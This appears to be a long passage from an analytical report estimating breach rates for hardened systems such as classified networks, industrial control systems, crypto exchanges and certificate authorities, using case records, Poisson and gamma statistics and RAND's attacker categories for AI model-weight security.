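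In the 2023 fiscal year, most of the commands and services that DOT&E assessed had effective outer defences but were often weak against attackers already inside. Its red teams of friendly attackers generally succeeded once they got in. DOT&E considers a persistent enemy "highly likely to penetrate any defensive perimeter, given enough time". Some of its red teams now stay on networks for much longer than the usual one or two weeks, which lets them find subtler weaknesses.

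Defenders at several commands had also become better at detecting intruders and stopped the red teams more often than in earlier years. Commands almost always did better when DOT&E returned after advising them on what to repair. This is some evidence that the hazard rate of a well-tested network can fall over time. But the improvement is measured against red teams, which may be falling behind hostile states. DOT&E warned in its 2019 findings that this gap was widening, and by 2023 the red teams had lost many of their most experienced people.

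Tests can also make defences look too good. Bunn and Sagan describe an investigation at Y-12, years before the protesters' break-in. It found that the security company's managers had been telling guards which buildings a mock attack would target, up to three weeks ahead. The company had earned scores of "outstanding" and $2.2 million in bonuses. A surprise exercise such as Eligible Receiver is harder to cheat on.

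### Whether the record is only a lower bound

Some people treat the public record as a minimum, because it leaves out breaches that nobody has found or that governments have kept secret. There is good evidence that both kinds exist. The CIA task force admitted that it could have missed the Vault 7 theft indefinitely. Officials took about 20 months to confirm agent.btz after the NSA found it, even though the press reported an attack within weeks and the Pentagon eventually chose to discuss the incident. General Keith Alexander, the head of the NSA, described the intrusion in a speech in June 2010, according to The Washington Times (2010), and Lynn's article followed in August. Bunn and Sagan note that nuclear operators routinely share reports of accidents, but have nothing comparable for security breaches.

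Recent years look especially safe because spies are often discovered late. At the end of 1983, Walker had been spying for 16 years and Hanssen had first sold secrets four years earlier, but neither would have appeared in a list of known cases. A spy who started in 2015 and lasted as long as Hanssen did would be discovered in 2036.

DOT&E went further in its report on the 2022 fiscal year, writing that years of its own work bore out the assumption behind *zero trust* design, which is that attackers are already inside the network. However, a red team's success is evidence that a network has an exploitable flaw, and doesn't show that a foreign state has found and used it.

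The opposite objection is that famous failures dominate the record, while nobody counts the years without a known breach. The US military had 15,000 networks and 7 million computing devices in 2010, according to a report on Lynn's article by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Most of them appear in no history of breaches.

Both sides are right, but about different numbers. If the known breaches are genuine, their count is a lower bound on the real number. A breach rate also depends on what counts as one system, and that choice can matter more than anything else. Suppose that attackers seriously breached the military's networks twice in 20 years. If all the networks together count as one system, the rate is 10% a year. If the 15,000 networks count separately, it is 0.0007% a year for each. The first figure would matter to a general who wants to know whether secrets will leak from any of them, and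 the second to the manager of one small network. Neither is a fair rate for a particular large network like SIPRNet, which has many more users than most of the 15,000.

A breach rate is a lower bound only if the systems are chosen without looking at which ones failed. A rough attempt treats three of the main American agencies that hold secrets, the CIA, the FBI and the NSA, as one system each. From 1979 to 2023 they provide 135 agency-years. At least four serious insider breaches began in that time: Hanssen in 1979, Ames in 1985, Snowden in 2012 and Vault 7 in 2016. That gives a rate of about 3% per agency per year. Counting other spies from the same agencies, including any still undiscovered, would raise the figure.

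The objection about famous failures applies to this figure too, because these three agencies are partly famous for their spies. If the list had ten agencies and the other seven had no breaches, the rate would be 0.9% a year. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only four breaches. If these were independent, the count for the three agencies would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.8% and 7.6% a year. The figures also apply to whole agencies with thousands of employees, so they would be far too high for a system that only a dozen people can use.

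Test results would be a better guide, because testers choose their targets before they know which ones will fail. GAO's finding about nearly all the tested weapon programmes therefore avoids the bias towards famous failures. But secrecy limits this evidence as well. DOT&E puts its detailed findings on each command into classified reports. Its findings on how well the F-22 fighter would survive a cyberattack are also classified, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). DOT&E also lacked enough data in the 2025 fiscal year to judge how well the systems that US Cyber Command uses for its own operations would hold up under attack.

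Such evidence may become scarcer. In June 2026 GAO warned that the Pentagon's drive to field weapons faster could outpace DOT&E's ability to check them first, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Weapons that enter service untested would have no known breaches, but also no evidence that they could resist one.

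## Access and damage: industrial control systems

An industrial breach has at least two dates that matter: when the attacker got in and when something physical changed. An intruder in a power station may do no harm for years, whereas a spy on a classified network does harm just by copying secrets.

An *industrial control system* is the equipment that runs a physical process, such as purifying water or generating electricity. Sensors measure pressure, temperature or speed. Small, rugged computers called controllers use those readings to open valves and start motors, and operators watch and adjust the process on screens. Many hazardous plants also have a separate safety system that shuts the process down if it becomes dangerous.

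Owners often keep industrial control systems separate from office networks and the internet. Controllers can stay in service for decades, and installing a security update may mean stopping the plant. Many older controllers carry out any correctly formatted command, because their designers assumed that only staff could send one. Separation therefore has to provide much of the protection that passwords and updates provide on an office network.

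### How well separation works

Separation helps, but attackers have worked hard to get around it. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malware designed to reach air-gapped networks, which were all the known examples according to IT Brief New Zealand's *ESET analyses malicious frameworks targeting physically isolated networks* (2021). They had appeared over 15 years, four of them in 2020. SecurityWeek reports that all 17 relied on USB drives.

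The review does not give a breach rate. One set of malware might have reached dozens of networks or none, and nobody knows how many isolated networks attackers tried and failed to enter. The four new sets in 2020 could mean attackers had become more interested, as SecurityWeek suggests, or researchers were looking harder. Researchers have found more cases since. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports ESET's finding that a group called GoldenJackal had stolen data from isolated systems.

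ESET counted only malware that could secretly carry information across an air gap. A spy needs such a channel to get secrets out, but a saboteur may only need to get a program in, so an air gap probably protects secrets better than it protects machinery. The program agent.btz entered US classified networks in 2008 but is not known to have delivered any secrets, perhaps because it lacked a channel for sending them out.

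Some networks are also less isolated than their owners believe. In Poland in December 2025, intruders moved from a wind farm to a heat plant that had no direct relationship with it, through a private mobile data network that both used. The industry treats such networks as secure and isolated, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska, the Polish computer emergency team, reports in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* that the configuration error that let the intruders through was common in Poland and is probably common abroad.

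### When attackers got in and when damage began

The table compares the best-known cases with recent ones. Stuxnet was malware that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran. Triton was malware that targeted the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the United States links to the Chinese state. China denies the link.

| Case | First known access | First effect | Discovery | Harm |
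|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Uncertain; an early version existed by November 2007 | Probably 2009 | June 2010 | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges destroyed |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | About spring 2015 | 23 December 2015 | Same day | About 250,000 people affected, for several hours |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | During 2016; month uncertain | 17 December 2016 | Same day | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour |
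| Triton | 2014, by some accounts | June 2017 | August 2017 | Two plant shutdowns, no injuries |
| Volt Typhoon | 2019 or earlier | None known | Made public in May 2023 | No known physical harm |
| Poland, large heat plant | March 2025, perhaps by a different intruder | 29 December 2025, on computers only | Same day; suspicious signs months earlier | No known outage |
| Poland, at least 30 wind and solar farms | By 8 December 2025 at some sites | 29 December 2025 | Same day | Lost contact with grid operators; generation continued |
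| Poland, smaller heat plant | 18 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 | First blamed on a contractor; the analysis took over three months | Turbine stopped briefly; customers kept their heat |
| US water systems | Unknown | July 2026 | Same month | Flooding, lost pressure and notices to boil water |

The number affected in Ukraine in 2015 comes from ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. The dates for the large heat plant and the wind and solar farms come from CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

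The time from first known access to first physical effect ranges from 11 days at the smaller Polish plant to about three years at the Saudi plant. The actual times may be longer, because an intruder's first entry may leave no trace. In Poland, the attackers destroyed evidence along their route to the smaller plant. The Record reports that investigators could reconstruct the route only because one router ran older software that kept its log.

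A long gap between access and damage can mean that the attackers needed the time to prepare. Someone who wants to stop a turbine has to learn which controller runs it and what the operators will notice. The intruders at the Saudi plant still seem to have been preparing in 2017, because the shutdowns look like mistakes. Their tampering caused a fault, and the safety system responded by stopping the plant. Time spent preparing counts toward how long the defences held. But if the attackers could already do damage and chose to wait, the defences had failed by the time they started waiting.

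#### Three Polish attacks on one day

The Polish attacks, which came during snowstorms and severe cold, show how much outcomes can differ when attackers strike several targets at once. One target was a large heat plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. An intruder was active there from March to July 2025, and intruder activity resumed late in the year. CERT Polska could not confirm that it was the same attacker, although the first intruder's interest in industrial equipment suggests that it was.

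On 29 December the attacker tried to destroy data across the large plant's network. Security software stopped the destruction on more than 100 computers where it had already started. The attacker altered the destructive program and tried again the same day, but failed again. The defences had let the attacker in but prevented most of the harm, so a study that counted only first entry would miss their main success.

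At the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the attacker stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff began restoring the equipment at about 7:30 a.m., while the attacker was still in the network, and no customer lost heat or power. At the wind and solar farms, the attacker damaged the remote-control equipment, but the farms kept generating electricity.

It is less clear how close Poland came to a blackout. According to The Record, a senior minister said the attacks on the farms and the large plant came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The two statements may refer to different sites, since the minister's figure is close to the number of customers the large heat plant serves.

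#### American water systems

In April 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned of Iranian-affiliated attacks that had already disrupted equipment in some cases (EPA, 2026). In July, attackers targeted more than 100 internet-connected systems in the water sector, according to a government advisory quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. They locked operators out of controllers, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported that some sites had to be run by hand for sustained periods. Officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

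Investigators had not publicly named a culprit when the first warnings of attacks on US water systems appeared. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, later attributed the attacks to Iran and described them as "months in the making". ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research on an Iran-linked group that spent 18 months preparing to tamper with industrial controllers, including those at American water utilities. The 18 months cover the attackers' preparation and don't show how long any one utility held out.

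### Access held in reserve

Volt Typhoon is the clearest case of long access without damage. US agencies said in February 2024 that the group had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years. They judged that it wanted to be able to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, partly because its targets made little sense for ordinary spying. The group stayed inside the network of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts for more than 300 days.

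An intruder with five years of access to a utility may have been unable to cause a blackout for some or all of that time, because access to the office network may not give control of the machinery. A breach is serious once the intruder can alter the physical process, whether or not they do. CERT Polska judged that the attacker had enough access to put generation at risk, so some of the Polish farms may have suffered a serious breach even though they kept generating. The public record doesn't show how many of the intruders in American utilities could alter the physical process.

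Waiting also risks discovery. If defenders had a 10% chance of finding an intruder each month, they would find 61% of intruders within nine months, and only about one in 550 would go undetected for five years. Some intruders did last that long, which suggests that the monthly chance was much lower at those sites or that there were very many intrusions.

A record of few attacks is also misleading when attackers hold access in reserve. Suppose hostile states could damage 100 of a country's 10,000 industrial sites, but would do so only in a war, and the chance of war is 2% a year. The chance of ten years without a destructive attack would be 82%, but in a war all 100 sites could fail in the same week. An attack rate calculated from the peaceful years would be close to zero and badly understate the danger.

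### Estimated time to compromise

The dates of real attacks don't show how quickly a skilled attacker could get in, because attackers may wait. In *Estimating Time-To-Compromise for Industrial Control System Attack Techniques Through Vulnerability Data*, Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt (2023) estimated this time from published vulnerabilities. They adapted a model by McQueen and colleagues that averages the times for an attacker's three possible routes.

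The data included 2,740 vulnerabilities in industrial products, sorted by type of product and type of weakness. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt matched these to 65 attack techniques in a public catalogue. They counted ready-made exploits in Metasploit, a common tool for testing security, and assumed that novices could use only the most reliable ones. A RAND study found that writing an exploit usually takes 6 to 37 days, so they assumed that experts would need 6 days and novices 37. They estimated from severity scores that novices could exploit 5% of vulnerabilities and experts 100%.

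The table gives their results in days for operators' screens and for protection systems, which guard equipment against faults.

| Product and type of weakness | Expert | Intermediate | Beginner | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's screen: access control | 6 | 15 | 98 | 3,594 |
| Operator's screen: information leakage | 6 | 16 | 59 | 2,501 |
| Operator's screen: denial of service | 6 | 15 | 27 | 716 |
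| Protection system: access control | 6 | 48 | 466 | 5,739 |
| Protection system: information leakage | 6 | 16 | 27 | 37 |
| Protection system: denial of service | 6 | 50 | 472 | 5,823 |

The first row shows where the numbers come from. The dataset contained ten access-control vulnerabilities in operators' screens, and a new one appeared every 322 days on average. The time an attacker needs when no known vulnerability is usable is

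t₃ = (1/f − 0.5) × b + t₂

where f is the share of vulnerabilities the attacker can exploit, b is the average time between new ones, and t₂ is the time to write an exploit. For a novice, t₃ is (20 − 0.5) × 322 + 37, or 6,316 days. The chance that a novice can exploit none of the ten known vulnerabilities is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The weighted average comes to 3,594 days, nearly all of it spent waiting for new vulnerabilities.

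Experts can exploit everything in this model, so they never have to wait. Their result is close to six days in every row mainly because the model assumes they need six days to write an exploit. The estimate is therefore not independent evidence that experts can break into industrial equipment in a week.

The figure of 37 days for a novice attacking a protection system is an artefact. The dataset had only four vulnerabilities of that type, all published on the same day, so the average time between them was zero. When Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt used the 14-day average for information leakage across all products, the estimate rose to 258 days.

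Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt had no suitable record of real break-in times to check the estimates against, so in their earlier article they compared their ranking of six power-grid attacks with another model's ranking. The rank correlation is about 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and with only six attacks that could easily be chance. They also mention that attackers often linger to explore a system, which makes the real time to compromise hard to determine even after an attack.

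The estimates also cover only weaknesses listed in vulnerability databases. They leave out deception and stolen passwords, so they would have been a poor guide to the Polish attacks, in which the intruders often logged in with existing accounts. They give the time it takes to compromise a device, not to damage the plant around it.

### Why there are few known destructive attacks

The denominator is again missing, because nobody has a reliable count of the industrial sites in service or of those that hostile states wanted to damage. Five attacks in the table clearly damaged or stopped an industrial process at a large facility or on a power grid: Stuxnet, the two in Ukraine, Triton and the one on the smaller Polish plant. If 10,000 comparable sites were in service from 2009 to 2025, five attacks in 170,000 site-years would be a rate of about 0.003% a year. If hostile states wanted to damage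 only 100 of those sites, the rate among those targets would be about 0.3% a year.

The total number of systems is better known in the water sector. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* puts it at 152,000 public water systems in the United States. The 100 or so targets in July 2026 would be about 0.07% of them. But some of those attacks may have failed, and the systems at risk were those exposed to the internet, which are far fewer. Many small waterworks are also not hardened systems.

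One attack can also hit many sites. *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026) describes an attack that disrupted refrigeration at about 700 supermarkets. Counting it as 700 independent breaches would make an estimated breach rate look far more precise than it is.

Four explanations could account for the small number of known destructive attacks. Owners may defend their sites well, or few people may want to damage them. Deterrence may hold back states that want to do damage but fear retaliation. Attacks may also go unrecognised or unreported. Different evidence would support each explanation.

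| Main explanation | Attempted intrusions | Success of friendly attackers in tests | Intruders found by inspection | Failures traced to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good defence | Many | Rare | Few | Few |
| Little motive | Few | Common | Few | Few |
| Deterrence | Many | Common | Many, doing no damage | Few |
| Unreported attacks | Many | Common | Many | Many |

**Good defence** explains part of the record, since security software prevented most of the harm at the large Polish plant. It doesn't explain why poorly protected sites are usually left alone. In December 2024 hackers cut off water to 450 homes in a Danish village, then raised the pressure until pipes burst. The control system's password was 1234, according to Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026). Tests on a random sample of sites would show how common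 such weak security is. The Pentagon's weapon tests found serious flaws in nearly every programme, which suggests that even expensive systems can be insecure.

**Lack of motive** is a plausible explanation for criminals, who can make more from ransom than from breaking a turbine. It is less convincing for political groups. Meduza lists attacks by Moscow-linked hackers on targets as minor as a funeral home, two wineries and a meatpacking plant, where an ammonia leak forced workers to evacuate. Decoy control systems could help measure motive by showing how often attackers try to do damage and how often they only look around.

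**Deterrence** is consistent with Volt Typhoon's long access without causing damage, and it would explain why Ukraine, already in conflict with Russia, suffered blackouts in 2015 and 2016. The Polish attacks are evidence against it. In July 2026, officials formally attributed the attacks on the farms and the large plant to Russia's Federal Security Service, and CERT Polska described them as "purely destructive". If that is right, Russia was willing to attack a NATO member's energy supply, and something other than restraint kept the harm small. Fear of retaliation may still have limited which targets it chose.

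Deterrence could also stop attackers from trying to get in, which would look like a lack of motive. Comparing attacks before and after a war begins would help to distinguish deterrence from a lack of motive, especially if investigators could tell whether attackers used access they already had. A wave of damage through access gained before the war would suggest that deterrence had been holding attackers back, although war also gives them new reasons to do harm.

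In three of the five attacks, the first effects looked like ordinary faults, which is unusually direct evidence that attacks can go unreported. The Iranian equipment failed for no apparent reason before a security team from Belarus identified Stuxnet, according to the Center for Internet Security's *SATAn Targets Air-Gapped Computers with Data Theft, Spying*. Engineers who examined the Saudi plant's first shutdown did not recognise an attack, and a second shutdown two months later exposed Triton. The smaller Polish plant blamed a contractor and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. Without them, the shutdown might have stayed on record as a contractor's mistake.

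CERT Polska therefore wants operators to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. Investigating a random sample of those failures would give the best estimate of how many attacks are missing from the record. If investigators examined 3,000 and found no attacks, they could be about 95% confident that attacks caused fewer than one in 1,000 unexplained failures. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, an industry with 10,000 unexplained failures a year would have ten hidden attacks annually, twice the five known cases from 17 years.

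## From breach records to a prior

To get a prior from these records, we need a count of breaches and a count of the system-years in which they could have happened. We have both for exchanges and certificate authorities, although the system-years for the authorities are a rough estimate. For classified networks and industrial control systems, we have cases but no sound rate, because nobody has a list of comparable systems that includes the ones that held. The rate above of about 3% a year for an American agency came from agencies that are famous partly because spies breached them, and the rate of 0.003% to 0.3% for an industrial site relied on invented numbers of sites.

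### Rates from counts

Suppose breaches happen independently at a constant rate of λ per system-year. The probability of exactly r breaches in T system-years then follows the *Poisson distribution*:

P(r) = (λT)ʳ × exp(−λT) / r!

The rate that makes the observed count most probable is r/T, the number of breaches divided by the total years of operation. For the early exchanges, this is 27 breaches in about 137 exchange-years, or 20% a year. For certificate authorities, it is 11 hacks in about 632 authority-years, or 1.7% a year, and counting only the three serious breaches gives 0.5%. At these rates, the chance of at least one breach within five years is 63% for an early exchange and 8% for a certificate authority, or 2% for a serious breach of a certificate authority.

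The precision of an estimated breach rate depends mainly on the number of breaches. With 27 breaches, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about two thirds of the estimate to one and a half times it. With only two, it runs from about an eighth of the estimate to three and a half times it, a thirtyfold range.

The number of systems can be even less certain than the number of breaches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, counted more than 600 certificate authorities that a browser would trust (EFF, 2011). According to flyingpenguin's *x.509 Certificate Danger*, the same survey found that Mozilla trusted root certificates from only 60 organisations. The difference probably comes from intermediaries, which browsers trust because a root authority has vouched for them. The US Department of Homeland Security was one such intermediary.

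The 11 hacks give a rate of 1.7% a year when divided among 57 authorities, or 0.17% when divided among 600. The 1.7% figure is too high because some of the 11 hacks hit companies that are not among the 57.

### The gamma-Poisson update

People usually have some idea of a rate before they count anything. A *gamma distribution* expresses that idea as a curve over all the possible rates. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape, and the height of the curve at λ is proportional to

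λᵃ⁻¹ × exp(−bλ)

The mean of the curve is a/b, and it carries roughly the weight of having already seen a breaches in b system-years. Multiplying it by the Poisson probability of the new data gives another gamma distribution, with a + r in place of a and b + T in place of b. The updated mean is therefore

(a + r)/(b + T)

Suppose the prior has a = 1 and b = 20, which gives a mean rate of 5% a year. The exchange record raises the mean to (1 + 27)/(20 + 137), or 18%. The certificate authority record, with three serious breaches, instead lowers it from 5% to (1 + 3)/(20 + 632), or 0.6%. Both results are close to the raw rates because the data far outweigh the prior. Ten clean years from a single system would lower the mean only from 5% to 3.3%.

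It is harder to decide how much weight to give a group's rate when estimating the rate for one member. Suppose an exchange has gone ten years without a breach. If we use the whole exchange record as its prior, with a = 27 and b = 137, the ten clean years lower its estimated rate only from 20% to 18%. But this prior assumes that all exchanges have nearly the same rate. If exchanges vary a lot, a better prior might be a = 1 and b = 5. The mean is still 20%, but ten clean years now lower the estimate to 7%. Data on more exchanges would make the average rate more certain but would not reduce the variation between exchanges, so the prior for one exchange should stay wide.

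### The rule of three

When a record contains no breaches, r/T is zero, which is plainly too optimistic. The *rule of three* gives an upper bound instead. The chance of no breaches in T system-years is exp(−λT), and this falls to 5% when λT is about 3. So the 95% upper bound on the rate is about

3/T

If the true rate were any higher, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a breach.

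Coinbase and Kraken have together operated for about 27 exchange-years without a known theft of more than $1 billion. The upper bound on the rate of such thefts is 3/27, or 11% a year, so even this long record is compatible with a fairly high rate. Showing that a rate is below 1% a year takes 300 system-years without a breach, such as 30 similar systems watched for ten years each, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000.

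For certificate authorities, Serrano and colleagues recorded no hacks from 2012 to 2017. Across 57 authorities, that is 342 authority-years, which gives an upper bound of 0.9% a year. But their count leaves out the false certificates that came from an Indian government body in 2014. Counting that as one breach raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and the bound to 1.4%. Even that is too low, because these are the six quietest years of a longer record, and the rule works only if the period is fixed before anyone looks at the results.

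The rule also treats unknown breaches as if they never happened, and it counts years with a latent flaw like eMudhra's as clean.

### Why doubt about the rate matters

So far, each estimate has ended in a single average rate. An average can be badly misleading over long periods, as a simple example shows. Suppose a system's hazard rate is either 0.01 a year or 0.5 a year, and both are equally likely. The chance that it survives ten years is

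½ × exp(−0.1) + ½ × exp(−5) = 46%

The average of the two hazards is 0.255. A system with that hazard would have only an 8% chance of lasting ten years.

| Years without a breach | Hazard of 0.01 or 0.5, equally likely | Hazard of 0.255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 77% |
| 5 | 52% | 28% |
| 10 | 46% | 8% |
| 20 | 41% | 0.6% |

The two columns are close after one year and then diverge, because soon almost all the survivors are low-hazard systems, as in the earlier mixture of weak and strong systems. Whenever a hazard is constant but unknown, the chance of long survival is higher than the average hazard implies.

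Survival is also informative. After five years without a breach, the probability that the system has the low hazard rises from 50% to

exp(−0.05) / (exp(−0.05) + exp(−2.5)) = 92%

The expected hazard falls from 0.255 to about 0.05, although nothing about the system has changed. This should reassure its owner only if the hazard really is constant, and not if an attacker has spent those five years learning about the defences.

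Most real doubt covers a range of rates, not just two. If it follows a gamma distribution, the chance of surviving t years is

S(t) = (b/(b + t))ᵃ

This is a form of the Pareto distribution, the long-tailed curve that fitted the time to first compromise in Holm's study of office computers. With a = 1 and b = 5, the mean rate is 20% a year, yet a third of systems last ten years and 9% last fifty. If every system had a constant rate of 20%, only 14% would last ten years and about one in 22,000 would last fifty. We should therefore expect long tails when a dataset combines systems with different hazards.

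### Choosing a reference class

Anyone who applies the breach rate of one group of systems to another system assumes that the two have similar value, attackers and defences, and that the rate comes from a similar period. Each of these assumptions can fail separately.

The 20% rate is an average over early exchanges whose trading volumes varied enormously. Average trading was 100 bitcoins a day or less in about 40% of the exchange-quarters that Moore and colleagues studied, and more than 10,000 in the top 10%. The 2013 study's chances of 20% for a small exchange and 70% for a large one can't be used as annual priors, because they describe whether an exchange had ever had a breach. D Magazine, a Dallas publication, repeated those chances without any time period.

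RAND's 2024 report on protecting AI model weights provides a scale for comparing attackers. It defines five categories based on the resources behind a single operation.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2. Professional, opportunistic | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
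| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| 4. Standard operations by leading institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | A handful of operations |

Insiders have far less money and expertise than a syndicate, but they are in the third category because they start with access and are about as costly to defend against.

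A prior based on certificate authorities may describe much weaker attackers than a system with valuable secrets would face. The intruder at DigiNotar, a certificate authority, seems to have been one person working for several weeks, which fits the second category. The five-month campaign behind the $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026, which the FBI attributes to a North Korean group, looks more like the third or fourth. The budget limit of the fourth category is a thousand times that of the second.

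The authorities' defences were not always strong either. Serrano and colleagues attributed 10 of the 11 hacks to improper security controls, and found that the causes were generally known, predictable problems. If it faces the same attackers, an organisation that has fixed those problems should expect a lower breach rate. Heavy spending on defence is weaker evidence of a lower rate, since DigiNotar was breached despite having hand scanners and interlocking doors.

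Rates also change with time. Nine of the 11 hacks of the authorities happened in 2011. Among exchanges, the risk of closing for any reason appears to have fallen a lot. Moore and colleagues estimated a median life of 796 days for exchanges up to 2015, while Mukherjee and Moore estimated nearly seven years for those up to 2022. Missing starting dates may explain some of that difference, and closure is not the same as a breach. Still, a rate from 2013 may be of little use for estimating an exchange's risk today. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially over time.

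Matching all four conditions leaves very few cases. For a large, modern exchange under attack by a well-funded group, the only cases are Binance and Bybit, and two breaches give a thirtyfold range for the breach rate. All the early exchanges together give a much narrower range, but for a different kind of target. There is no rule for how much similarity to trade for more data. A reasonable approach is to calculate the rate for several classes and see how much it changes.

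### Biases and their direction

Lists of famous failures make breach rates look too high. By the dates in the table that Moore and colleagues published, the 26 exchanges with a recorded breach were in service for about 51 exchange-years. Counting only these exchanges, their 27 breaches give a rate of about 53% a year, compared with 22% for all 80 exchanges. RAND names American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and the Iranian nuclear programme as organisations that spent heavily on security and still suffered severe breaches. This list shows that heavy spending doesn't guarantee security, but it can't be used to estimate a breach rate because it includes only organisations that were breached.

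Undetected and unreported breaches make breach rates look lower than they are. Serrano and colleagues report that in eight of the 11 hacks of authorities, someone other than the authority disclosed the problem. They thought it reasonable to believe that their data was missing tens of incidents of all kinds.

EFF examined the lists of cancelled certificates that authorities publish and found direct evidence of missing cases. By October 2011, 14 organisations had given "CA compromise" as a reason, and at least four of them had first done so since June. Serrano and colleagues count at most ten hacks up to the end of that year. At least four of the 14 therefore reported a compromise missing from that count, although some may have used the label loosely. There may be others, since no reason was given for more than half of the two million cancellations.

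The correction for unreported breaches could be very large. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) matched 213 publicly reported breaches to 184 of the 3,398 companies on two American stock exchanges. Over ten years, the reported rate was about 0.6% per company per year. Westland cites industry estimates that only 3% to 30% of breaches become public, which would put the true rate between 2% and 21%. Most of these companies were not hardened systems, and the data include lost laptops and papers, so neither rate is a suitable prior here. But if reporting were equally poor for hardened systems, the correction would matter more than any of the statistical uncertainty.

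Omitting defunct systems can bias a breach rate in either direction. Leaving out exchanges that collapsed early makes the rate for exchanges too low. Counting DigiNotar among the 11 hacks but not among the 57 certificate authorities makes the rate for authorities too high.

Lists of exchanges also differ in which ones they include. Mukherjee and Moore compared three websites that track exchanges. One listed 610, another 822 and the third 1,768, but only 180 appeared on all three. They had to drop 82 exchanges from part of their analysis because the recorded starting date was later than the last day of trading.

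Changing definitions can also raise or lower a rate. Between their two studies, the exchange researchers stopped counting Bitcoin Market, which had lost money when PayPal reportedly froze its accounts. They began counting BitMarket.eu, which had kept part of its infrastructure or funds with another company that thieves robbed. For certificate authorities, SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* begins with two cases from 2008 in which Mike Zusman exploited weak checks to obtain certificates for other people's websites. Nobody broke into an authority's servers in either case, so a count of hacks would omit both.

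The estimated breach rate for certificate authorities depends heavily on what counts as a breach. Besides the 11 hacks, Serrano and colleagues list 12 incidents with false certificates and 18 in which an authority might have issued false certificates. Counting all 41 would raise the rate from 1.7% to 6.5% a year.

These biases will cancel out only by luck. For exchanges, the list of breaches is fairly complete, and the main worry is unreported losses. For classified networks, the record overrepresents famous cases and omits spying that was never detected. Both biases are severe, and nobody knows which is larger.

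### Expert judgement

Experts may know about attacks that never became public, so their judgement could fill some of the gaps in the public record. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 people, including national security staff, security specialists from industry, and staff of leading AI companies. They helped score the feasibility of 38 attack methods, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for each of the five categories of attacker.

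The scores rise steeply with the attacker's resources. Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw scores 1 for amateurs, 4 for syndicates and 5 for both standard and top-priority state operations. Reaching an air-gapped network scores 2 for a standard state operation and 4 for a top-priority one. Bribery scores 4 for both syndicates and standard state operations.

Each score rates how likely one operation is to carry out one method successfully, where success means only that the method helps the attacker towards the weights. A score of 5 therefore does not mean that a breach is nearly certain. The scores assume the victim is an average technology company with basic security, not a hardened system. RAND does not give the probability that each score represents.

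To turn such a judgement into an annual rate, we need to know how many operations each target faces. According to RAND, the most capable states can each run more than 100 operations of the fourth category every year. Suppose one state ran 100, each with a 50% chance of success. If it spread them evenly over 1,000 targets, it would breach about 5% of the targets a year. If it aimed five operations at each of 20 targets, each target would have a 97% chance of being breached at least once. Both cases use the same expert judgement of feasibility, so the difference comes entirely from how the state chooses its targets.

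The way RAND collected the scores also limits their precision. Experts commented on draft scores, and most commented on only a minority of the methods, so some final scores may reflect the draft more than a broad consensus. RAND set aside opinions that contradicted known cases, such as a claim that a group could not do something it had already done. This is sensible, but it can raise scores more easily than lower them, because successful attacks leave better evidence than failed ones. Experts also agreed less about the two strongest categories of attacker than about the other three, and public data are scarcest for the strongest attackers.

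RAND's 2026 successor report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the ideas and techniques behind AI progress instead of model weights. It keeps the same five categories of attacker and draws on a workshop with 20 experts to assess 44 methods. Each expert judged whether a method was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that most experts thought an attack was possible, not that it would usually succeed.

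Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that several attack methods were feasible even for amateurs, mainly because defenders made mistakes. The experts worried most about people, who can give away a valuable idea in conversation. The breach rate therefore depends on what the system protects, since nobody could pass on terabytes of model weights that way.

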